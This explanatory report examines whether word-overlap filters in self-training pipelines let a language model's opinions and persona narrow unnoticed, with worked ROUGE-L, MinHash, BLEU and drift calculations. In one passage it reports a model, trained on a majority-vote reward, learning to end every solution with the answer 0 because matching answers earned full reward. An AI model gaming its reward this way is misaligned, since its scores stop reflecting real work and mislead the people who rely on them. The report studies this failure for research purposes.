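# Filters for new wording and the hidden narrowing of values and character in self-trained language models

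## What is self-training, and what would hidden narrowing be?

Self-training means training a language model on text that the model or an earlier version of it wrote. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a large body of text, and for years people wrote nearly all of that text. Developers now use models to generate some of it, because human-written examples are expensive and in limited supply. Model-written text has also spread across the web, so anyone who trains on scraped pages trains partly on the output of earlier models, even if they don't intend to.

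Models tend to repeat themselves, so many pipelines include a lexical novelty filter, a rule that rejects or penalises a text whose words overlap too much with texts already in the pool. A well-known example is the filter in Self-Instruct, an early method for having a model write its own training tasks. Such a filter compares only the words of texts, not their opinions, moral views or voice. The texts that pass could therefore look varied while their opinions and tone converge. The questions are whether this happens in practice and how to detect it.

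### One round of the loop

The model samples texts in reply to a set of prompts, a filter throws some away, and the developer trains a model on the rest. The newly trained model then writes the next batch. One pass through these steps is a generation.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran a nearly bare version of this loop on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models of OLMo-2, an open model family. They prompted the models with fragments of 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus, or with nothing. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens of new text and was then trained further on that text. In some one-round runs, they also filtered the text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The model generated three times as much text as needed, and they kept the most predictable, middle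 or least predictable third.

None of it helped. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and its perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12. Nakamura and colleagues infer that when self-training does improve a model, the improvement probably comes from the people who designed the prompts and filters. If so, published results disagree partly because they come from different self-training loops.

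### Choices that change the outcome

The outcome of self-training depends a good deal on which model each round starts from. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran two versions of self-training with a small Qwen model that wrote professional biographies. In one, every round started from the same original model, so only the text carried over between rounds. In the other, each round continued training the previous round's model, so changes to its weights accumulated as well.

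Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on their own answers. With preference training, the trait grew reliably when each round continued from the last model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original.

Developers must also decide what to do with old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two policies by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data, including the original stories. For a simplified linear model, they proved that error stays below a fixed bound when data accumulates,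 however many rounds are run.

However, they measured error, which is a poor guide to variety. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences, such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce faces with glasses or accessories.

Some loops mix these choices. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) kept a growing pool of training data. Each round, they added fresh human posts to it and trained a new base model, drawn from four small ones.

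The training step itself comes in two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example texts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair, training lowers this quantity:

−log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

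Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability a frozen reference copy gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss falls when the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one more than the reference did. Unlike SFT, which only supplies text to copy, DPO also supplies text to move away from. In Roe and colleagues' preference loop, the latest model supplied the chosen answers and the original model supplied the rejected ones, so every round rewarded the ways the model had already changed. That probably explains part of the growth they saw.

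In self-play, the model writes the prompts too. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a "Challenger" and a "Solver" from one base model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and gets the most reward when about half of the Solver's ten answers agree, a sign that the problem is hard but not impossible for the Solver. It loses reward for problems worded like others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of the ten answers agreed, treating the most common answer as correct. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes and solves coding tasks that a computer can check.

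Self-play has since moved beyond tasks with checkable answers. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to open-ended requests, using DPO and again a penalty on repeated wording. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the other two roles. A model could lose many more of its opinions by training on its own requests for advice or conversation than by training on its own equations.

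### Model collapse

The best-known worry about such loops is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the data, meaning rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

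Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model even at the time, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Each generation trained on text written by the previous one. When none of the original articles were kept, perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When a random tenth of them were kept, the damage was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

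Shumailov and colleagues ran a side experiment that is directly relevant to wording filters. The damaged text was full of repeated phrases, so they tested whether repetition was causing the collapse by penalising the models for repeating themselves while writing. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse. This is an early case in which pressure for fresh wording failed to stop the models from degrading, although the penalty was applied during writing rather than as a filter afterwards, and nobody measured opinions.

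Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. They take the loss of rare content seriously, but object that many of the alarming results assume developers throw away all earlier data each round, which they consider unrealistic. Below, model collapse means the loss of rare content, and later of quality, under repeated training on generated data.

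Hidden narrowing would be harder to spot than an obvious decline in writing quality, because a model could go on producing fluent, accurate and freshly worded text while expressing fewer and fewer points of view.

### Layers of variety

A strict rule against word overlap can accept a sentence that repeats an opinion already in the pool and reject one that opposes it. Suppose the pool contains "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour." The rule would accept "A peak-time fee on downtown traffic makes sense," which takes the same side, because the two sentences share no words. It would reject "Cities should not charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour" because it adds only one word, even though it takes the opposite side.

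Texts can vary in several layers, and each layer needs its own measure:

- **Words.** Lexical diversity is the variety of words and word sequences.
- **Grammar.** "Should drivers pay to enter the centre at rush hour? They should" changes the construction and little else.
- **Meaning.** Semantic diversity is variety in what texts are about and what they assert. One writer may want the fee for cleaner air and another to pay for buses.
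- **Stance.** This is the position a text takes on a stated question: for, against or undecided. The clean-air writer and the bus writer mean different things and have the same stance.
- **Persona.** This is the stable character behind the text, including tone, habits of style and personality traits. A jokey writer and a solemn one can both support the fee.

Normative diversity is the variety of opinions, moral judgements and value priorities across a set of texts. It includes both the positions expressed in the texts and the considerations presented as important.

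*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty mathematically for exercises that a model writes for itself. The function that maps each problem to the reasoning skills it requires is many-to-one. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can look quite different from one about cars and wheels but need the same solution. Similarly, a model can express the same stance, such as support for a traffic fee, in countless ways.

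### Narrowing, shift and amplification

Narrowing means that the spread of stances or styles shrinks. A shift means that their average moves. Amplification means that one trait or bias grows stronger from one generation to the next. Each can occur without the others, though people easily confuse them, as the invented figures below show. The figures describe answers to the traffic question, with "for" scored +1, "undecided" 0 and "against" −1. The disagreement column gives the chance that two randomly drawn answers take different stances. The last column shows how heated the tone is on average, from 0 to 100.

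| | For | Undecided | Against | Average stance | Chance of disagreement | Heat of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | +0.30 | 62% | 20 |
| Narrowing only | 30% | 70% | 0% | +0.30 | 42% | 20 |
| Shift only | 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.30 | 62% | 20 |
| Amplification only | 50% | 30% | 20% | +0.30 | 62% | 45 |

In the narrowing row, every opponent of the fee has vanished and the average has not moved at all. An auditor who tracked only the average lean of the model would report that nothing had happened. The shift row is a mirror image of the start, with a new majority and as much disagreement as before. In the last row the model argues more angrily for the same mixture of views. (Amplification does move the average of the trait that grows, here the heat. It need not touch the stances.)

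*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a starker, theoretical version of the narrowing row. Its simple model learns the shares of its options from n samples, generates n new samples from those shares, and repeats, with no outside data. On average across many loops, the shares stay where they began, but within each loop the expected chance of disagreement is multiplied by (1 − 1/n) each generation. With 100 answers per generation, the 62% in the table would fall to about 38% after 50 generations.

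Every loop eventually settles on a single option, and its chance of settling on any given option equals that option's original share. If a hundred loops began from the starting model, about fifty would end unanimously for the fee, thirty undecided and twenty against, so the pooled results would have about the same split as the starting model.

Narrowing and shift can also happen together. When a loop repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples, the spread shrinks towards zero while the centre drifts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growing error in this textbook case comes from the drift, although readers tend to attribute it to the vanishing tails. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, hold the centre fixed and show that the spread still almost surely shrinks.

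These effects can also occur separately in real models. Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification if the trait's score, out of 100, is at least 15 points above the first trained model's at the fourth round or later. In their preference-training runs, the range of likely continuations at first widened as the trait grew, so the trait was amplified without narrowing, at least as measured by how unpredictable the text was. That measure may not track variety of opinion. Kovač and colleagues found that political lean could strengthen, weaken or reverse over the generations, depending on the lean of the human posts in the mix. None of these changes in lean shows whether the spread of views narrowed.

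### The question in testable form

Earlier studies have found reassuring measurements that failed to show an underlying change. In mathematics self-play, Li and colleagues found that the penalty for repeated wording fell during training while repetition of the underlying problems rose. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports something similar for an image model trained over six rounds on a mix of real and generated pictures of clothing. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share.

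The biography experiment is a language example, though it concerns bias rather than variety. Proskurina and colleagues tested one version in which each round continued training the previous round's model. After the first round of training on generated text, the gap between men and women in how well the model recognised their professions rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while a general knowledge score barely moved, from 42.1 to 42.0. The knowledge score was a late warning sign, falling to 32 by the fifth round.

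For opinions and character, the corresponding test would give every generation the same prompts and collect the same number of answers from each. It would then measure how much those answers vary in wording and how much they vary in stance or persona. Hidden narrowing has occurred if the variety of wording holds steady or rises while the variety of stance or persona falls by more than chance would explain. A shift in the average or a stronger trait would not count. To find out whether the filter contributes to the narrowing or merely fails to reveal it, the experimenter would also need to run an identical loop without the filter.

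## How do filters for new wording work, and what do they let through?

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, write its own training tasks. They started with a pool of 175 hand-written tasks. At each step they showed the model eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. The filter let a new instruction into the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. The model then wrote inputs and answers for the instructions that passed. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, which Wang and colleagues used to train GPT-3.

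Developers still use the 0.7 rule. In *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), small language models practise mathematics on problems they write themselves, starting from 500 written by humans. *SeRL* takes its threshold directly from Self-Instruct and adds rules about keywords, length and difficulty. But the 0.7 rule is wasteful. According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), it discards about half of the instructions a model generates, while a looser threshold of 0.85 discards roughly a fifth.

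### ROUGE-L, worked through

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 as a way to grade automatic summaries against human ones, so a high score originally meant success. The L version rests on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words stand between them. Call its length L, and let the two texts have m and n words. Precision is L/m and recall is L/n. The usual way of combining them, the F1 score, simplifies to

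ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose a pool contains the eight-word sentence "Cities should ban private cars from their centres." The table shows how a 0.7 rule that ignores capitals and punctuation would treat five invented candidates.

| Candidate | Side | Shared words, in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities should not ban private cars from their centres | against | 8 | 0.94 | rejected |
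| From their centres, cities should ban private cars | for | 5 | 0.625 | admitted |
| Towns should ban private vehicles from their downtowns | for | 5 | 0.625 | admitted |
| Keep automobiles out of downtown because streets belong to people | for | 0 | 0 | admitted |
| Drivers deserve access to every street | against | 0 | 0 | admitted |

The negated sentence has nine words and shares eight of them with the original, for a score of 16/17, or 0.94. The rule therefore rejects the only candidate that contradicts the stored sentence. It accepts a candidate that uses the same eight words but moves three of them to the front, because the reordering shortens the common subsequence to five words. Replacing three words with near-synonyms has the same effect.

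In the last row, an opponent of the ban who uses different wording passes the filter as easily as a supporter does, so the rule itself favours neither side.

Adding "not" to a sentence already in the pool will nearly always trigger the rule. Adding one word to a sentence of n words gives a score of 2n/(2n + 1), which is above 0.7 for anything longer than a single word. Whichever of a sentence and its negation enters the pool first therefore keeps the other out. Self-Instruct compares instructions rather than opinions, but the arithmetic is the same. "Argue that cities should ban private cars from their centres" would block the same instruction with "should not", which scores 0.95.

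### MinHash, for collections too large to compare pair by pair

The finished Self-Instruct pool contains about 1.4 billion pairs of instructions. That is manageable when an instruction averages 16 words. For billions of web pages, comparing every pair is hopeless, and developers use a shortcut called MinHash, which *SEDD* (2025) describes as a standard way to find approximate duplicates. It goes back to Andrei Broder's work on the resemblance of documents, and runs roughly like this:

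1. Cut each text into overlapping phrases of, say, three words. The similarity of two texts is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of distinct phrases in the two together. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity.
2. Apply a hash function, which turns every phrase into a random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number for each text. Every phrase in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the chance that both texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity.
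3. Repeat with, say, 100 different hash functions. Each text now has a signature of 100 numbers, and the proportion of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity of the texts.
4. Split each signature into 20 bands of five numbers, and compare only those texts that match on at least one whole band.

For a pair with similarity J, the chance of reaching that comparison is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰. This is 99.96% at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.6% at 0.2, so the method skips nearly all dissimilar pairs and misses very few similar ones.

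MinHash is less strict than ROUGE-L on short texts. The car-ban sentence and its negation share four of nine distinct three-word phrases, a similarity of 0.44, so a filter that removes texts above 0.8 would keep both. But two 300-word form letters to a city council that differ by a single "not" share 296 of 301 phrases, a similarity of 0.98, and the filter would probably delete one of them as a copy.

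### The R-Zero penalty

Self-play systems train the model that writes the problems, so they can penalize repetition instead of forbidding it. Huang and colleagues do this in R-Zero with BLEU, another borrowed score, which researchers developed in 2002 to grade machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of one text's word sequences that also occur in a second text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the first text is shorter than the second.

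R-Zero computes the distance between every two problems in a batch as

d(i, j) = 1 − BLEU(i, j)

and then merges problems into clusters for as long as the average distance between two clusters stays below 0.5. Every problem pays for the size of its own cluster:

penalty = λ × (problems in the cluster) / (problems in the batch)

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. They subtract the penalty from a difficulty reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer, and replace any negative result with zero.

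A repeated problem of ideal difficulty can get a higher reward than a unique one that is slightly too easy, even after the penalty for repetition. If 32 problems in a batch of 128 are rewordings of each other, each of the 32 loses 0.25 from its reward, while a problem with no near neighbour loses less than 0.01. A reworded problem on which half of the Solver's answers agree gets 1 for difficulty and 0.75 in total. A unique problem on which 70% of the answers agree gets 0.6 for difficulty and 0.59 in total.

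The penalty fails on the car-ban example in much the same way as the 0.7 rule. BLEU between the sentence and its negation is 0.66 or 0.68, depending on which is the reference, so the distance is about a third and the two opposing views would share a cluster. "Keep automobiles out of downtown" is at the maximum distance of 1 from the sentence it agrees with. Huang and colleagues applied the penalty only to mathematics problems, which didn't require distinguishing a view from its opposite.

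Newer systems have kept the idea. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) added a record of the Solver's past errors to guide new problems, but kept R-Zero's reward for training the Challenger. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) counts a problem's neighbours within a BLEU distance of 0.5 and multiplies their share of the pool by ten, so a problem whose neighbours make up a tenth of the pool can receive no reward.

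### What the filters are good for

All of these rules take little compute. Huang and colleagues say that any similarity measure would have worked, and that they chose BLEU because it is fast and training repeats the calculation so many times. A batch of 128 problems contains 8,128 pairs. Comparing strings requires no second model or human judge, and anyone can check why the rule rejected a text.

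The filters also remove real copies, which do harm. *SEDD* summarises earlier findings that removing duplicates improves a model's predictions on held-out text and saves computation. Near-copies that appear in both the training and test data also inflate test scores, so removing them makes the scores more reliable.

The benefit also appears in self-training. When Fang and colleagues removed the ROUGE-L rule and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the same number of steps, it scored 48.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 52.6% with the rule. On problems that involve reading tables, it scored 64.6% instead of 70.6%. The gap on the hardest problems was only 0.4 points. Removing R-Zero's penalty also lowered its mathematics scores. The results from Fang and colleagues cover one model and one subject, but they are a good reason to keep the filters.

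Wang and colleagues introduced their rule "to encourage diversity" of tasks and did not claim that it measured values. They checked the result by listing the main verbs and objects of the instructions and measuring overlap with the original 175. Some later descriptions overstate what such rules do. Huang and colleagues write that their penalty discourages "semantically similar" problems, and Fang and colleagues use the same phrase about their ROUGE-L rule. Both scores measure shared wording, which reflects meaning only to the extent that texts with similar words tend to have similar meanings. That link is loose for mathematics problems, and the car-ban example shows that opinions sharing more words can be further apart in meaning.

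### What gets past them

The gap between wording and stance in the car-ban example grows as texts get longer. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* that with increasing length, the overlap in word sequences falls to zero even between a text and its paraphrase, so the paraphrase looks new. A filter on whole essays may therefore reject little except copies and templates, even if every essay argues the same case.

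*CriticGen* (2026), which builds a dataset of critiques and improved answers, filters out near-duplicates and then reports the share of word sequences in each field that are distinct. It takes the high shares as evidence that the texts are not merely repeated templates. That conclusion is fair, but it would hold even if every critique had reached the same verdict, so the scores don't show that the judgments vary.

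Many filters also check only the prompts, although the model's opinions are in its answers. A thousand differently worded questions about transport, schools and taxes pass the 0.7 rule whether the model answers them from a dozen political positions or from one. Wang and colleagues also had rules for answers, but none concerned variety of opinion. Within each task, they dropped exact copies and examples that paired the same input with different outputs. This makes sense for a factual task, where at least one of the outputs is probably wrong. Applied to "Should cities ban private cars?", the same rule would remove cases in which the model had given two different answers.

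Wang and colleagues did find one kind of sameness in the answers. When the model wrote inputs for a classification task, they tended to fit one label. For example, when asked for sentences to test a detector of grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones. Filtering the instructions with ROUGE-L could not fix this. The researchers fixed it by having the model list the possible labels first and then write an input for each.

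SeRL's filter makes the problems more varied, but its training makes the answers more alike, because the model, like R-Zero's Solver, earns reward for matching its own most common answer. On a contested question, this would directly reward the model's majority stance. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting may not suit tasks without a definite answer, such as writing, but add that many questions can be recast as multiple choice. Opinion questions can be recast that way too, which would allow majority voting on them but wouldn't make it appropriate.

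One of their experiments produced an extreme version of the problem. They switched off the difficulty rule, which discards problems that draw too much or too little agreement, but left the wording filter on. The model soon began ending its solutions with the answer 0, often after reasonable working, because identical answers earned full reward whether or not they were right. Its score on MATH-500 fell to 11.6%. The fault lay in the reward. The wording filter worked as designed, but it compared only the problems, so it did not stop the answers from collapsing to a single value.

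The third gap is that R-Zero compares each problem only with others in the same batch, so the Challenger can reuse problems from earlier batches without penalty. Li and colleagues call this a "local" illusion of diversity and distinguish it from the illusion created by comparing surface wording. If the same filter were applied to opinions, a model could repeat one argument in every batch, as long as it did not repeat it much within any single batch.

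Other filters compare new text with a random sample of the whole history, which is decent protection against common templates but weak protection against occasional copies. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores each new tweet by its BLEU overlap with 100 randomly chosen stored tweets, and has the model rewrite it if the score is 40 or higher out of 100. The developers set that limit by looking at real tweets, which is more careful than borrowing a number. If the store holds 10,000 tweets and one of them is a near-copy, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it. A phrase found in a twentieth of the stored tweets would almost always appear in the sample.

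Self-Instruct does not have this gap, because it compares each new instruction with everything in the pool. This takes more computation as the pool grows, and research on more efficient methods continues. *PUFFER* (2026), for example, covers near-duplicate removal for growing collections. Checking against the full pool helps catch repeated wording, but the rule still compares only wording.

### Removing repeats by meaning

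Filters can also compare meanings. Most methods for this use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Developers then measure the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

A widely used method is SemDeDup, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes its use on video clips instead of text. The developers computed an embedding for every clip, sorted the embeddings into 10,000 clusters, and compared clips only within their own cluster. They kept the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates and removed the rest, which cut the training data by about 30%.

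For text, comparing embeddings catches repeats that no string comparison can. *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning web text, first removes documents with overlapping word sequences, then looks for repeated meaning in the rest. Some clusters from the second stage held hundreds of thousands of documents, and up to 99.96% of a cluster was redundant. An embedding filter can also compare answers. *STELLAR-E* (2026) embeds each instruction together with its answer and discards pairs too close to another pair. In principle, such a filter could detect that "Keep automobiles out of downtown" repeats a view already in the pool.

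A filter that uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates may delete an opposing view before a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People rated the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Cao also made a negated version of the first headline. One popular embedding model scored the negation as more similar to the original (0.94) than the paraphrase was (0.82).

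Eight of the nine models in that example scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. *CuraWeb* mentions 0.95 as a typical fixed cut-off for semantic filters. If a score of exactly 0.95 counts as a match, a filter would have discarded the negation with six of the nine models and the paraphrase with only one.

The headline result is an unfavourable case. Across all sentence pairs that people rated as near-equivalent, the paraphrase came out closer than the negation about 77% of the time. For pairs rated as only roughly similar, it came out closer close to half the time. Cao used simple negations of single sentences, and newer embedding models may do better. But the problem extends beyond the word "not". *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) reports that sentence embeddings are good at grouping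 texts by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic.

*CuraWeb* uses a weighted vote for pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00, because a hard cut-off could delete useful technical documents that merely resemble others. All nine of Cao's negated headlines fall in that range. The vote might save some of them, but it is meant to keep technical knowledge, and no one has tested whether it preserves disagreement.

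Better embeddings would solve only part of this. Even if a filter recognised every restatement and never confused a view with its opposite, a pool could still contain ten arguments for banning cars (cleaner air, quieter streets, safer cycling and so on) and none against. The filter would rightly keep all ten because each makes a different point, and it could not add an opposing argument that the model never wrote.

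## Why might views narrow while the wording stays varied?

A model could stop producing one side of an argument by chance, because a step in the pipeline favours the other side, or because the model already favoured that other side before training on the data. The calculations below illustrate each process with invented numbers. They assume that each new model exactly copies the mix of stances in its training data, which real training does only roughly.

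### Many wordings, one stance

If each word in a ten-word sentence in favour of banning cars has three interchangeable versions, the sentence can be worded in 59,049 ways. Two of these wordings reach 0.7 on ROUGE-L only if they share at least seven of their ten words. An error-correcting code (the ternary Golay code with one position dropped) picks out 729 wordings in which no two share more than six. Self-Instruct's 0.7 rule would admit all 729, even though they all express the same opinion.

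Stance is also a small part of a text's total variety. Variety can be measured in bits, where a choice between two equally likely options is 1 bit. An even split between two stances therefore adds 1 bit, while the choice among 59,049 wordings adds 15.8. If every opponent of the ban vanished, the total would fall from 16.8 bits to 15.8, or about 6%. If the number of wordings also doubled, the total would not fall.

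Varied wording therefore doesn't guarantee varied views. But it doesn't cause views to narrow either, so the narrowing must have another cause.

### Loss by chance

Suppose a model answers a question "for" 80% of the time and "against" 20% of the time, and the next model trains on 50 of its answers. On average ten of them will be against, but seven or thirteen would be unremarkable, and the next model starts from whatever share turned up. The chance that two answers disagree begins at 0.32. With N answers per generation it shrinks on average by the factor (1 − 1/N) that Seddik and colleagues derived, so after 20 generations it is

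0.32 × (1 − 1/50)²⁰ ≈ 0.21

This can happen even if nobody prefers either side. A wording filter can't undo the loss, and it can make the loss faster by shrinking the sample. If the filter removed half of the 50 answers and the developer didn't replace them, N would be 25 and the result would be 0.14.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a small population. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that the simplest version of self-training exactly matches the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of drift. *Words as alleles* (2010) had already proved a similar equivalence for learners who pass on how often they use competing words. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) also interprets the loss of diversity in language models as drift.

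Real networks can lose variety more slowly or more quickly than the drift formula predicts. Gilestro found that two simple sequence-generating networks lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost it more quickly because it concentrated on its most common outputs, and it went from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations. Language models also generate sequences, so 0.21 may overstate their loss, but the sequence-generating networks Gilestro tested learned from an artificial dataset and were very different from a modern language model.

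### Unequal selection

Developers rarely keep texts at random. Suppose a quality check keeps answers that are "for" 1.2 times as often as answers that are "against". If p is the share "for", the share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.2p / (1.2p + (1 − p))

The odds multiply by 1.2 each generation. A 60% share means odds of 1.5. After ten generations the odds are 1.5 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 9.3, which is a share of 90%. The chance of disagreement drops from 0.48 to 0.18.

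Now add a wording filter that admits a fraction f of the texts on each side:

p′ = 1.2fp / (1.2fp + f(1 − p))

If a filter accepts the two stances equally, f cancels, and the share is 90% after ten generations whether the filter is strict or lenient. Such a filter therefore does not slow the narrowing.

A filter could slow the narrowing of views by rejecting the majority's texts more often, plausibly because the pool contains more majority texts for a new one to resemble. If the filter admitted 80% of "for" answers and 90% of "against" answers, the share of "for" answers would reach 74% instead of 90%. But the filter could also make the narrowing worse, since a stored sentence blocks its own negation and the majority's version will usually be stored first.

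The unequal selection itself can come from people. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request and the user picks one to enlarge. Many of those picks ended up in JourneyDB, a public dataset. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when models train on such picks. They give each output x a reward r(x) and assume that people choose it with probability proportional to e^r(x). If people choose from a very large number of options and the next model trains only on the choices, then

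new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

The stance formula also applies here, and a reward gap of 0.18 gives the factor of 1.2. When people choose from only four options, the same gap raises a 60% share to 86% in ten generations instead of 90%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop raises the average reward to its maximum and eliminates differences in reward. Only the highest-reward outputs remain, in the same proportions to each other as at the start. So if the reward depended on stance but not on phrasing, one stance would take over while all of its wordings survived in their original proportions.

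The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution and learns it perfectly, and the experiments used artificial data and small images rather than opinions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a related image experiment in which a model trained on curated output drew more and more aeroplanes, the class the curation favoured. The theory also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model and still lists collapse of diversity as a risk.

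In text pipelines, the chooser is often a reward model, trained to predict which answers people will prefer. If the raters favored one side, or just liked a tone that is more common on one side, the reward model could pass on that preference.

A language model used as a judge could have a similar effect if it favoured its own style, even with no preference between stances. Suppose it keeps 60% of answers written in its own cautious style and 40% of the rest. If 80% of undecided answers and 50% of committed ones are in that style, it keeps 56% of the undecided answers and 50% of the committed ones. Over ten generations, that ratio of 1.12 would raise the undecided share from 30% to 57%. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recommends an evaluator from a different model family, to avoid rewarding text merely for resembling the evaluator's own.

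### Iterated learning

Views could also narrow without any selection, because a model's own leanings affect what it learns in every round. Researchers who study the evolution of human language call this process iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned the same way.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies a chain of learners who all start with the same prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages. Each learner sees some data, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the new probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a learner holding a given language converges over the generations to that language's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. This happens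 because every learner applies the prior again, while the initial data enter the chain only once.

With only two options, the long-run share of A has a simple form:

share of A = (rate of switching from B to A) / (rate from B to A + rate from A to B)

Suppose 6% of learners taught by an opponent of the car ban become supporters, and 2% of those taught by a supporter become opponents. If each learner teaches the next, the chance that a learner supports the ban approaches 75%, even if the first teacher opposed it.

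Convergence to the prior does not necessarily narrow views, because a broad prior gives a broad result. Views can narrow much more if learners always choose the most likely stance instead of picking one at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose the prior is 60% for and 40% against, and each learner sees one example from a teacher. Half of all examples fit both stances equally well, and the other half point to the teacher's stance 95% of the time. Learners who pick at random end up 60% for. Learners who choose the most likely stance end up 95% for, because they choose "for" whenever the example is uninformative. A prior of 51% would also give 95%. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the same point about human languages, where weak learning biases may be enough to produce near-universal features.

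Language models normally pick words at random, but developers often lower the sampling temperature, which makes the model favour likelier words. At 0.8, the default in Guo and colleagues' experiments, a one-word answer that the model would otherwise give 60% of the time appears 62% of the time. If each new model exactly reproduced the frequencies in the previous model's output and developers sampled it at 0.8 again, the answer would reach 98% in ten generations. The effect is much harder to predict in a long answer, where the stance doesn't depend on a single word.

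Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models. They assume that each generation settles on its most likely hypothesis, which could be a rule, a preference for brevity or a taste for rhyme. They prove that after enough generations all the probability is on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that the pipeline's checks allow. The model can still produce many different answers from that hypothesis, and they present this as a way to get answers that are both diverse and correct. On a contested question, though, the model would express one view in many different wordings.

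In one experiment, a model invented acronyms from examples in its prompt, and later rounds drew their examples from its own output. The model tended towards acronyms that were also common words. In runs that began with ten common-word acronyms, common words eventually made up 96% of the output when the examples came from the model's latest batch, 83% when they were drawn at random from everything so far, and 50% when only uncommon acronyms could serve as examples. Of the filters tried, only this last one, which targeted the bias directly, restrained it.

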